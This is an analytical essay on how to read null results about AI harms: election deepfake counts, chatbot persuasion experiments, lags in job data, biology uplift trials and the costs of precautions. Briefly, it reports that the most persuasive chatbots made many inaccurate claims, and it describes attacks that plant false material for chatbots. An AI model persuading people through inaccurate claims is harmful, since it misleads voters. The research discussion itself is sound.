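Payroll records let economists identify workers who lost out even when total employment is stable. Because ballots are secret, election researchers know how many votes each candidate received but not how people who saw a deepfake or argued with a chatbot voted. The conclusion that AI did not swing the 2024 elections therefore depends on indirect evidence, mainly counts of AI fakes and decades of research on how hard voters are to persuade. Since 2025, large experiments have also measured how well chatbots change people's political views.

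### Counting the fakes

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute identified 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election of July 2024. They found 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, the IET reports. According to TechInformed, an earlier report by the institute found AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023.

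Much of the material was crude. According to The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), an article from the institute's security research center, most of the viral fakes in the UK came from members of the public, many of whom claimed to be joking or trolling. A Russian-linked operation used chatbots to rewrite real news stories but often left its prompts in the text. Few people engaged with these articles, although Russian influencers spread some to tens of thousands of users.

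Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. Their review, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some were parodies, and in another case a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. In misinformation about the US election, the News Literacy Project found "cheap fakes", which use older techniques such as slowing down video, seven times as often as AI content.

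If a voter would have fallen for a fake made without AI, the AI version did no additional harm. This argument is good for a single video but weaker for large volumes, because AI can lower the cost. At $300 each, 10,000 fakes made without AI would cost $3 million. According to Tuquero, the audio for a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary cost $1 to make.

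*Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests another reason so many fakes did not deceive. Influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, because hidden use could damage their reputations or get them into legal trouble.

Several other groups kept lists. Brennen and colleagues compare their archive at New York University with one at Purdue University, and Kapoor and Narayanan cite one from the German Marshall Fund. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) searched 482 news articles for cases in France.

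| Who counted | What they counted | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral fakes in the UK general election | 16 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral fakes in the French and EU elections | 11 |
| DGAP | AI cases in news about France, January to mid-July 2024 | 14 |
| New York University | AI use in US political communications | 71 |
| WIRED | AI use in elections worldwide in 2024 | 78 |
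| German Marshall Fund | Election deepfakes worldwide since September 2023 | 133 |
| Purdue University | Political AI content since 2017, including posts by ordinary users | Just under 500 |

The totals depend heavily on where people looked and what they counted. Stockwell told the parliamentary committee that the Turing researchers monitored open sources. A fake therefore entered their count only if it spread widely in public and someone confirmed that AI had made it. They would usually miss a voice message in a private WhatsApp group, a well-written AI article, or a fake about a county council candidate. They would also usually miss many small fakes that together reached as many people as a big one. For example, 5,000 posts that reach 2,000 people each get 10 million views in total without any of them going viral.

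The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024) explains that the best methods for finding synthetic content still rely on manual review, which is too slow for large volumes. Counts can also mistakenly include content made without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan found that one video in WIRED's database featured a hired actor.

Researchers could estimate how many cases they miss by comparing lists. Suppose two teams search independently, one finds 14 cases and the other 11, and 5 cases appear on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 14, or 36%, so its 11 cases are probably about 36% of all cases, which puts the total at about 31. In practice this estimate would be too low, because both teams read the same newspapers, find the same famous fakes and miss the same obscure ones.

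### What an election result can show

Even a complete list of fakes would not show how many votes they changed. To measure that, researchers need an estimate of what the result would have been without them, and the best available one is usually a forecast based on polls. If errors in forecasting the margin between two candidates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and AI shifts the margin by half a point, the chance that a single race's result differs significantly from the forecast is 5.2%, compared with 5% if AI has no effect. An unsurprising result is therefore practically no evidence against a half-point shift.

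Averaging over many races helps. If AI influences some races and not others, the number of races needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* points is:

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × 4 / *d*)²

| Shift in the margin | Races needed with AI influence | Races needed without |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 16 | 16 |
| 2 points | 63 | 63 |
| 1 point | 251 | 251 |
| Half a point | 1,004 | 1,004 |
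| A quarter of a point | 4,014 | 4,014 |

No country holds 2,000 comparable national races at once, and even these numbers are optimistic because they are based on independent forecast errors, whereas polls in neighboring districts often miss in the same direction. Campaigns also choose where to use AI, and they probably use it most in close races, which differ from safe ones in spending, turnout and many other respects.

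The forecast is a flawed baseline too. If a deepfake changes people's minds three weeks before the vote, the final polls already include its effect, and the result will match the forecast even if the deepfake changed many votes. And if both parties use AI equally well, the margin stays the same even if thousands of people change their vote. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference* notes that research on foreign influence operations also lacks an agreed way to measure effects.

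Yet half a percentage point can decide an election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, or about 0.01 points.

Margins do set a minimum size for any effect that changed the winner. In 2024 Kamala Harris's shortest route to the presidency was to win Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, which she lost by about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 points. For AI to have changed the outcome by this route, it must have shifted the margin in Pennsylvania by at least 1.7 points. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so about 60,000 of the state's 7 million voters would have had to switch. A shift of that size could still go undetected when forecasts are off by 4 points. Whether it is plausible depends on how persuasive AI is and how many people it reached.

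### How persuasive are chatbots?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1.

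Two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in a back-and-forth conversation than when people read a 200-word message by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the change in their views.

Giving the models personal information about each voter, so that they could tailor their arguments, added only about 0.4 points, though such tailoring is a common fear about AI. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, whether or not the claims were right. Fact-checking rated 16% of claims as inaccurate on average, and 30% in the most persuasive setups, which moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. The errors may be a side effect of making so many claims, because instructing a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

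People can change their opinion about a policy without changing their vote. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The US experiment involved more than 2,300 people two months before the vote, according to The Good Men Project. Participants reported how they would vote if the election were that day, both before and after the conversation.

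| Election | Extra support for the first candidate | Extra support for the second candidate | Effect of one conversation on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (Harris and Trump) | 3.1 points | 2.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Canada (Carney and Poilievre) | 8.4 points | 9.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Poland (Trzaskowski and Nawrocki) | 9.5 points | 6.3 points | 7.9 points |

The middle columns compare people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the opponent's. In the US, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 points higher among people who talked to her chatbot than among those who talked to Trump's. Adding the differences for the two candidates gives a 5.3-point gap in the margin between opposing chatbots. If both chatbots were equally effective, each moved the margin by half of that compared with no conversation, or 2.6 points, which is the figure in the last column.

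The effects were smaller in the US, perhaps because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier. The chatbot's use of facts also mattered. When it had to argue for Poilievre without facts or evidence, it raised his support by 2.5 points instead of 7.2, measured from before the conversation to after it. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect on voters' attitudes remained more than a month later. The effects were larger than those researchers typically find for video advertisements.

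The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns. Someone who doesn't know a chatbot is partisan might be less guarded, but might also have no reason to spend ten minutes discussing a candidate with it.

### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that measured behavior instead of opinions. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and had chatbots ask them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared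 with a neutral conversation.

The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second study, arguing with information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions, but it produced the smallest rise in signatures of eight strategies (16.2 points). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the effects on behavior were mostly among existing supporters. In an election, the equivalent would be getting supporters to vote. The US experiment of 2024 partly supports this, because each chatbot raised its own side's stated likelihood of voting by more than 2 points, mainly among people not already certain to vote.

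Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures, and they warn that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behavior. But this null result is too imprecise to rule out a moderately strong link in either study. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5. It was 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, with an interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.8.

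Signing also takes less effort than voting. People could sign minutes after the conversation, while they were still taking a paid survey. A voter may have to remember the conversation for weeks and then stand in line.

### From a conversation to a vote

A laboratory effect is only one part of a chain:

shift in the margin = share of voters who have the conversation × effect on the margin × share of the effect left on election day

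The next table shows how many voters would need to talk to one side's chatbot to produce each target shift, assuming that nobody talks to the other side's. The second target is the shift that would have changed the winner in Pennsylvania in 2024.

| Effect of one conversation | Share left on election day | Voters needed for a half-point shift | Voters needed for a 1.7-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
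| 2.6 points (US) | All of it | 19% | 64% |
| 2.6 points (US) | A third | 57% | Impossible |
| 9.1 points (Canada) | All of it | 5% | 19% |
| 9.1 points (Canada) | A third | 16% | 56% |

Far fewer people than this had such conversations in 2024. Simon and Altay cite a six-country survey in which 5% of people said they had used generative AI to get the latest news, rising to only 7% by 2025. Most of these people were probably using chatbots that nobody had instructed to win votes. We can therefore rule out partisan chatbots as the cause of Trump's victory with far more confidence than the vote count alone would allow.

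The third row is more worrying in a close race for a minor office. If voters know little about the candidates, a conversation might have as large an effect as it did in Canada, and a campaign that reached one voter in 20 just before election day could gain half a point. Stockwell warned the committee that local races are more vulnerable because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and there are fewer fact-checkers.

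The hardest part is getting people's attention. Participants in these experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the most persuasive conversations, which are long and full of information, are also the hardest to get people to have voluntarily. The table also doesn't account for an opponent responding with a chatbot or an ordinary leaflet.

Field experiments could test the whole chain, at least for turnout, because US states record who has voted (though not for whom). A campaign could offer a chatbot to a random half of voters and later compare their turnout with that of the other half. But if 5% accept the offer and the conversation makes them 2 percentage points more likely to vote, turnout in the group offered the chatbot rises by only 0.1 points. If about half of all voters normally turn out, researchers would need nearly 4 million people in each group for an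 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### Limits on persuasion, or missing data?

Simon and Altay argue that known limits on persuasion make large effects unlikely. People have to notice a message before it can affect them, and during a campaign they already see more political messages than they can absorb. They tend to seek out content they agree with. New information usually changes their views only a little, and it influences their vote less than habits such as party loyalty, which often form early in life.

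Much of the evidence comes from field experiments on ordinary campaigning. Simon and Altay cite Kalla and Broockman, who combined 40 such experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine new experiments, and the average effect was again zero. Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. In a third study, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

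These results are also null or nearly null, but they are much stronger evidence than a calm election because the experiments had control groups and the advertising study was large enough to detect a small effect. Simon and Altay can therefore base their argument on a mechanism that researchers have tested many times, rather than on the 2024 null result, which is merely consistent with it. They also made the prediction in advance, since they expressed doubts in 2023 about AI's influence on elections.

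In March 2025, four months before Simon and Altay published their paper, Brennen and colleagues criticized observers for a different inference, which was to conclude from the few known cases that AI hardly mattered. One of the phrases they single out comes from the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's review. Brennen and colleagues conclude that too little is known to say what effect AI had, because platforms withhold the data needed for a proper search.

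This objection is convincing against arguments that rely on the count. If the New York University archive held 7,100 examples instead of 71, an argument based on scarcity would fail. Simon and Altay's main argument would still hold, because voters' attention is limited however many fakes exist. Part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument doesn't depend on the count either, since they think people mostly believe falsehoods that fit their existing views. Missing data can't refute that, although better data could show how many people saw each fake and whether any of those people were undecided.

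Simon and Altay's argument is weakest where AI differs from ordinary campaigning. Chatbots can answer a voter's objections, which advertisements can't do, and this makes them more persuasive. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with AI can change people's opinions, but they reply that the experiments paid people to take part, and that persuading voters with AI currently costs more than traditional methods because voters are so hard to reach. This is a good reply for 2024, but these obstacles are less permanent than people's reluctance to change their minds. The reply could stop being true if many voters got into the habit of asking chatbots about candidates and someone influenced the answers.

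They also suggest that AI may persuade best when the evidence supports its claims, which would limit its use for deception. The 2025 experiments cast doubt on this because the most persuasive setups were also among the least accurate. People apparently find a large number of plausible claims persuasive, and few check them during the conversation.

The 2024 result also reflects limited use of AI. Simon and Altay cite a report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, which found that most campaign teams used AI for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails and social media posts, and that many staff did not know how to do more with it. A technology that campaigns barely used for persuasion could hardly have changed many votes, so the result is weak evidence about what will happen when they use it properly.

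### The 2026 midterms

Linzer and Harper warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* (2025) against mistaking the calm of 2024 for stability. CETaS, the Turing Institute's security research center, reported new kinds of misuse in elections during 2025, including attempts to reduce turnout and disinformation that was harder to debunk. It also described attacks that plant false material for chatbots to pick up, which could influence voters who never see a political advertisement.

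Before the US midterms of November 2026, official campaigns openly published deepfakes of their opponents. In October 2025, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, spoke words he had actually said in an interview with a news outlet. A month later, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia, published a video in which a fake Jon Ossoff, the Democratic incumbent, mocked farmers in words Ossoff never said.

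These cases show why counts from different years are hard to compare. Both videos used AI to imitate an opponent, but a researcher who counts only false statements would include the second and might leave out the first. The count would also rise if campaigns became less embarrassed about using AI, even if the number of deceived voters stayed the same.

The midterms provide more races than a presidential election, but still too few. All 435 House seats were up for election. If AI influenced half of these races and forecasts had errors of 4 points, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 1.1 points. But many House seats are so safe that nobody polls them carefully. With 40 competitive races, 20 in each group, the shift would have to be 3.5 points for the same chance of detection. A study of the results alone could detect a very large effect but would miss most shifts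 that could decide a close seat.

Brennen and colleagues proposed that platforms add a column to the advertising data they let researchers download, stating whether each advertisement used AI. Researchers could then see how often campaigns used AI, in which districts, and how many people saw those advertisements. Combined with the laboratory effects, this data would put a realistic upper limit on the number of votes the advertisements could have changed, though it would not show how anyone voted.

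### Harms that a vote count would miss

AI can do harm during an election without changing the winner. Stockwell reports that people made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians during the UK campaign, and that many of these women described feeling distressed or "sick". According to The Strategist, the researchers also saw online harassment increase against people who appeared in political fakes. A politician can be targeted in these ways and still win by the margin the polls predicted.

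People can also do harm by claiming that real footage is fake. In 2024 a claim spread online that photographs of a large crowd at a Harris rally must be fake, because her plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane was at the wrong angle to reflect the crowd, and that thousands of people had been there. Once voters know that AI can make convincing fakes, a politician caught misbehaving in a real recording can dismiss it as fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. A list of deepfakes would not include such cases, because the recordings are real.

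Exaggerated warnings can contribute to this problem. In the UK, a parliamentary candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, so people wrongly claimed he did not exist, and he received online abuse. Stockwell blames excessive speculation about AI for creating conditions in which such theories spread. He also found that some voters were unsure whether genuine election material was real. If supporters of every party become equally suspicious, the parties' vote shares need not change.

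Deepfakes can also make people angrier without changing their votes. Daniel Schiff told Tuquero that deepfakes seemed to have been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties and reinforcing false beliefs about candidates. A voter who already opposed a candidate casts the same ballot after coming to believe an invented story about them.

The hardest harm to observe may come before the campaign begins. Stockwell warns that sexual deepfakes could discourage women from standing for election. The results would then list fewer women, but they would not show who had decided against running, or why. To find out, researchers would have to ask people who never became candidates.

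## How late do totals move, and what moves first?

A null result on job losses or biological attacks may only mean that the harm has not arrived yet. These harms have no fixed date, unlike an election, where the count includes any votes that AI changed. Totals such as the unemployment rate are lagging indicators, which move only some time after the process they reflect has begun. Four delays separate a new AI model from a published finding about its effects: people have to adopt the model, their use of it has to change something, the change has to reach the official data, and researchers have to publish.

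### From a capable model to a changed workplace

US companies have taken years to adopt generative AI. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite a Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of employers used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% did in October 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any part of the business. By this broader measure, the share rose from 17% to 24% by October 2026. Large firms adopt sooner. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. About two-thirds of employees therefore worked for companies that did not report using AI three years after ChatGPT's release.

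Many employees started using generative AI before their employers adopted it. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed adults used it for their jobs. Computers spread more slowly, reaching 25% of workers in 1984 and 46% in 1993. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product, which they consider to be GPT-2 in 2019 for AI and the mass-market computers of 1977. From those dates, AI took seven years to reach a similar share of workers, and computers took sixteen. Hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work, so the starting point is debatable, but counting from ChatGPT and the IBM PC gives about three and a half years for AI and twelve for computers. Either way, the delays seen with earlier technologies probably overstate how long AI will take to spread.

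Adopting a technology may have little effect until people reorganize their work. The standard example is the electrification of factories. Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery. According to Devine (1983), electric motors provided about 78% by 1929, 45 years after they were first used in a factory. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity already supplied just over half of manufacturing's power in 1919. Yet manufacturing output, relative to the labor and capital used, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades before then, and it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

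At first, factory owners mostly added electric motors to plants designed for steam. Each motor turned a shaft that drove a group of machines, so the machines had to stay near the shaft. The larger gains came when every machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-story buildings, and shut one department without stopping the others. But it rarely paid to replace an old plant that still worked, and many owners waited until the investment boom of the 1920s.

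An economist who looked for productivity gains from electricity in 1910 would have found very little. That null result would have been correct at the time but a very poor forecast for 1925. The delay could have been shorter or longer, since David and Wright credit the later gains partly to cheaper electricity and to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages rose 50% to 70% faster than prices in a decade.

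Paul David compared electric motors with computers in 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had not raised measured productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, trace part of the problem to investments that official statistics measure poorly. If 10 of a company's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its procedures around new software, the company sells less with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by about 10%, although it has built something valuable. When the new procedures start to raise output, measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity. *The Productivity J-Curve* estimates that counting such investments in computing would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

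These examples concern gains, and losses may come sooner. Esposito and Zhang compared industries by how much patents from the 1980s could automate their work. By 1982, firms founded before 1977 had lost more jobs in the more exposed industries. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with a further loss of about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, with an interval from 1.3% to 8.6%. Newer firms may have offset some of these losses by 1998, but the later estimates are too imprecise to tell. A recession in the early 1980s may also have hit the exposed industries harder. Still, a company can stop hiring replacements for clerks who leave long before it learns how to use computers to grow, so the slow gains from electricity are a poor guide to how soon AI might eliminate jobs.

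### From an effect to a published finding

Payroll records show a lost job fairly quickly but miss much of the work that replaces it. A copywriter who loses a job and goes freelance drops out of payroll records and enters the Census Bureau's count of businesses without employees, which is published much later. Esposito and Zhang, writing in November 2026, used a count that ended in 2024. In 2024, the number of these businesses rose by 1.56 million, while private payrolls gained 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and the count can't show whether AI contributed to the increase.

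A delay in recording new work can exaggerate a harm instead of hiding it. Esposito and Zhang simulated an economy in which AI gradually reduces the labor that existing products need and leads to new products. Total paid hours fall by at most 0.23%. But if new work takes an average of one to three years to enter the statistics, the recorded fall is 0.6% to 1.0%, and the recovery appears up to five years late.

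Publication takes more time. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) used the acknowledgments in 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) to look for effects on the assistants who clean data and write code for economists. The share of papers that thank an assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% afterward. Part of this fall may be a return to normal, because the share was highest in 2021 and 2022. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, the fall is 2 to 2.5 percentage points, and whether it is statistically significant depends on how Wallsten counts.

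The papers come out well after the assistants have done their work, and Wallsten could not measure the lag. If economists typically hire an assistant two years before a paper appears, papers published in October 2026 reflect hiring in October 2024. AI tools that can carry out a multi-step analysis with little supervision arrived only in 2025, and economists need time to learn how to supervise them. Wallsten concludes that the record is evidence against fast replacement of assistants but not against a slow reorganization of research.

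Thanks to assistants did fall sharply in one part of Wallsten's data, NBER's series on statistical methods. Authors there thanked an assistant in 29% to 52% of papers each year from 2018 to 2025, but in only 2 of 28 papers in 2026. If the true share were still 40%, a count that low would occur about once in 9,000 times. Wallsten noticed the drop after inspecting every research program, but even a search through 20 programs would rarely produce such a result by chance. Yet the same authors thanked assistants in 39% of their other papers that year, so they had not stopped using them. Wallsten also had AI models carry out the study, from collecting the papers to drafting the text, and he considers this evidence of what the tools could do by late 2026.

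### Every null result has a date and a model version

The Active Site trial ended on August 22, 2025, and Hong and colleagues dated their paper February 18, 2026, six months later. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. The AI group received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so the trial provides almost no evidence about Opus 4.1. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, or the effect of models combined with additional tools.

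More rigorous studies tend to test older models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomized trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months before publication. For the median preprint, which researchers post before a journal has reviewed it, the gap was 3 months. Readers who want evidence about a current model therefore often have to rely on weaker studies.

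Summaries of a result can easily omit the date and the model, as in "AI doesn't help beginners make viruses." A summary that includes both, such as "The models of summer 2025 did not detectably help beginners finish within eight weeks," is less memorable but remains true when better models appear.

### A harm that doubles every year

Suppose a harm starts at a tenth of a study's detection limit (its minimum detectable effect) and doubles every year.

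| Years since the start | Size of the harm, as a multiple of the detection limit | Chance that a study detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 61% |
| 3.3 | 1 | 80% |
| 4.3 | 2 | Over 99% |

In Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers, the limit is about 600,000 extra people out of work. A harm that began with 60,000 people and doubled every year would reach that limit after log₂(10), or about 3.3, years. If researchers then took a year to publish, the number would have doubled to 1.2 million by the time readers learned about the first 600,000.

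Early null results are almost no evidence against such a harm. If the harm is real, the first three annual studies, in years 0 to 2, would all return null results about 69% of the time, compared with 86% if there is no harm. Someone who was 50% sure of the harm before these studies should still be about 44% sure afterward.

But doubling every year is an assumption, and a harm that stopped growing at half the limit would produce much the same early results. AI use by US firms grew by about two-fifths in the 11 months to October 2026, a rate that would double it in about 22 months. A harm growing at that rate would take about six years to reach the limit.

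### When delay stops being an excuse

People who predict a harm can always respond to a null result by saying it is too early to tell, and they are often right. But if they specify which measure the harm would appear in and by when, each year without it is evidence against the versions of the prediction in which the harm comes quickly.

Suppose a critic expected a harm to arrive all at once, at the full detection limit. Three annual studies would all miss it less than 1% of the time, so someone who began 50% sure of it should be only about 1% sure after three null results. Those results would barely lower belief in the slower harm that doubles every year. But if the studies in years 3 and 4 also found nothing, belief in the slower harm should fall from 50% to well below 1%.

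Esposito and Zhang's simulations lead to a similar conclusion about jobs. If AI made computing 50% more effective overnight, paid hours would fall by about 4.6%. Spread over two years, the same improvement could cut hours by up to 1.9%, and over seven years by no more than 0.6%. US payroll data through early 2026 show no sudden break, which Esposito and Zhang take as ruling out an overnight improvement of that size. They accept that a seven-year spread would look the same in those data as no effect. The percentages depend on the assumed size of the improvement. Esposito and Zhang both work for micro1, which sells human training data to AI companies.

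In the gradual version, total hours never fall far, because new work appears while old work disappears. Anyone who attributes today's flat total to slow adoption but expects it to collapse later has to explain why new work wouldn't replace the old work fast enough. Esposito and Zhang expect a gradual effect to show first in differences within occupations and in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs, so those are better places than total payroll to look for evidence against a gradual effect.

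Some pessimists do accept tests of this kind. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) presents a model in which rapid AI adoption weakens demand across the economy. The paper makes eleven predictions, each with an indicator, a data source and a result that would refute it. Its early evidence is less convincing. Wages grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI between 2019 and 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT's release.

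### Which measures move first?

A leading indicator tends to move before the total. To validate one, researchers have to compare its past signals with what later happened to the total. This is difficult for AI harms because most of the totals have not moved.

| Leading indicator | What it may anticipate | What can cause a false alarm | Validated so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job starts and job postings | Lower employment in exposed occupations | High interest rates, or the end of a hiring boom | No |
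| Intermediate steps in a trial | More people finishing the whole task | An early lead that disappears at the last step | No |
| Incident reports | Larger or more frequent attacks | More searching, or more willingness to report | No |
| Usage data | Wider adoption, and any effects of it | Harmless use, or a change in the survey question | For adoption, but not for harm |

Hiring data have probably produced one false alarm about AI already. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that the job market for exposed workers and graduates was worsening before chatbots reached the mass market. Blaming chatbots for that early decline would have been wrong, and the decline makes the later fall in young people's job starts harder to interpret. Evidence from job postings is mixed. Esposito and Zhang cite a tracker by the data company Revelio Labs in which postings for the most exposed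 occupations were 29% below those for the least exposed by August 2026. But a study summarized in *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms* (Oh Lam, 2026) found little evidence of a decline in postings for exposed jobs. Firms also fill jobs through referrals and internal moves, so fewer postings need not mean fewer hires.

In the biology trial, the AI group led at every step except the last step of the DNA task. A forecaster who relied on that task's earlier steps would have wrongly predicted that more people would finish it with AI than without. Such a forecast would have failed in one of the four tasks, which are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the final difference was small enough to be chance. The trial can be linked to an actual outbreak only through forecasts like those Parry and colleagues collected, and there is no record of such outbreaks to check those forecasts against.

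Incident reports may reveal dangerous attempts before one succeeds, but the counts depend on how hard people look. Suppose an AI company finds 10 cases of misuse one year and 20 the next. Misuse may have doubled, or the company may have gone from catching a tenth of cases to catching a fifth. Outsiders can't tell which unless the company also reports how it searched.

Usage data have the best record. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that about 9% of US firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption was in line with that figure by the end of June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20% to 23% of firms surveyed between December 2025 and May 2026 expected to use AI within six months. The actual share was 24% in October, so firms' plans were again about right. But the survey could have caused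 a false alarm in November 2025, when a new question raised the reported share from 10% to 17% within about a month. Accurate forecasts of adoption also can't show whether users will do any harm.

Even a fairly good indicator gives many false alarms when the harm is unlikely. Suppose it gives a warning in 80% of cases where the harm is coming and in 20% of cases where it isn't. If the harm had a 10% chance to begin with, a warning raises that to only 31%. A second, independent warning raises it to 64%. But job starts and job postings are not independent, because high interest rates reduce both.

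### A trial every six months

In biology, researchers could keep their evidence more current by repeating the trial. Righetti, who coauthored it, proposed in a February 2026 post for METR that such trials run about twice a year, and more often over time. Companies would still run quick benchmark tests on each new model, and the trials would show whether those tests were reliable.

The first trial cost $1.9 million. By Righetti's figures, two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and models often outscore experts on a benchmark within months, which makes it much less useful for ruling out danger. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, because the first trial took four people more than a year. Later trials should be faster to set up.

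Repeating the trial at the same size would not solve its lack of power. A trial with 153 participants has roughly 85% power to detect a 15-percentage-point rise in completion, an example Righetti mentions, but only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Four trials over two years would cost $7.6 million at the original price, and there would be about a 17% chance that all four missed a doubling of the odds. Pooling the four trials would give about 80% power, but the result would be an average across the different models tested over those two years.

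Slow publication would also reduce the benefit. If trials ran every six months and each took six months to publish, the newest available result would come from a trial that had ended six to twelve months earlier. Running trials every three months would cut that delay to six to nine months. Keeping the six-month schedule but publishing within a month would cut it to one to seven months, and would probably cost much less.

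Righetti limits the proposal to releases that companies can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds a danger, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The schedule is also too slow if even a few months of extra risk would be intolerable. For periods that require constant evidence, Righetti suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out.

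## What should be done while the totals show nothing?

Even if researchers ran a new biology trial every six months, companies and governments would have to make many decisions before the results arrived. If they act on a harm that isn't there, they waste resources on the precaution and lose any benefits of AI that it blocks. If they wait and the harm is real, they suffer losses they could have prevented. A null result makes it less likely that waiting is a mistake, but it doesn't change how much damage either mistake would do.

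### Comparing the two errors

A simple rule takes both errors into account. A precaution is worthwhile if:

probability that the harm is real × loss averted if it is > cost of the precaution

Suppose a harm would cost society $1 billion, and a precaution costing $1 million would halve that loss. If the harm is real, the precaution saves $500 million, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the harm is real exceeds 1 in 500, or 0.2%. Someone who is 99% sure the harm doesn't exist should still pay for the precaution, because a 1% chance of saving $500 million is worth $5 million.

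A null result changes this decision only if it moves the estimated probability across the threshold. Suppose an official thinks a harm has a 30% chance of being real. A study then returns a null result with a likelihood ratio of 0.42, the ratio calculated from Active Site's counts for a doubling of the odds of success. The official's estimate should fall to 15%.

| Cost of halving a loss of 1,000 | Threshold | At 30%, before the null result | At 15%, after it |
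|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 100 | 20% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 250 | 50% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The null result halves the probability of the harm but changes only one of the three decisions. Dropping the cheapest precaution would be justified only if the result were more than 200 times as probable without the harm as with it. Even for a study with 95% power, a null result is only 19 times as probable without the harm as with it.

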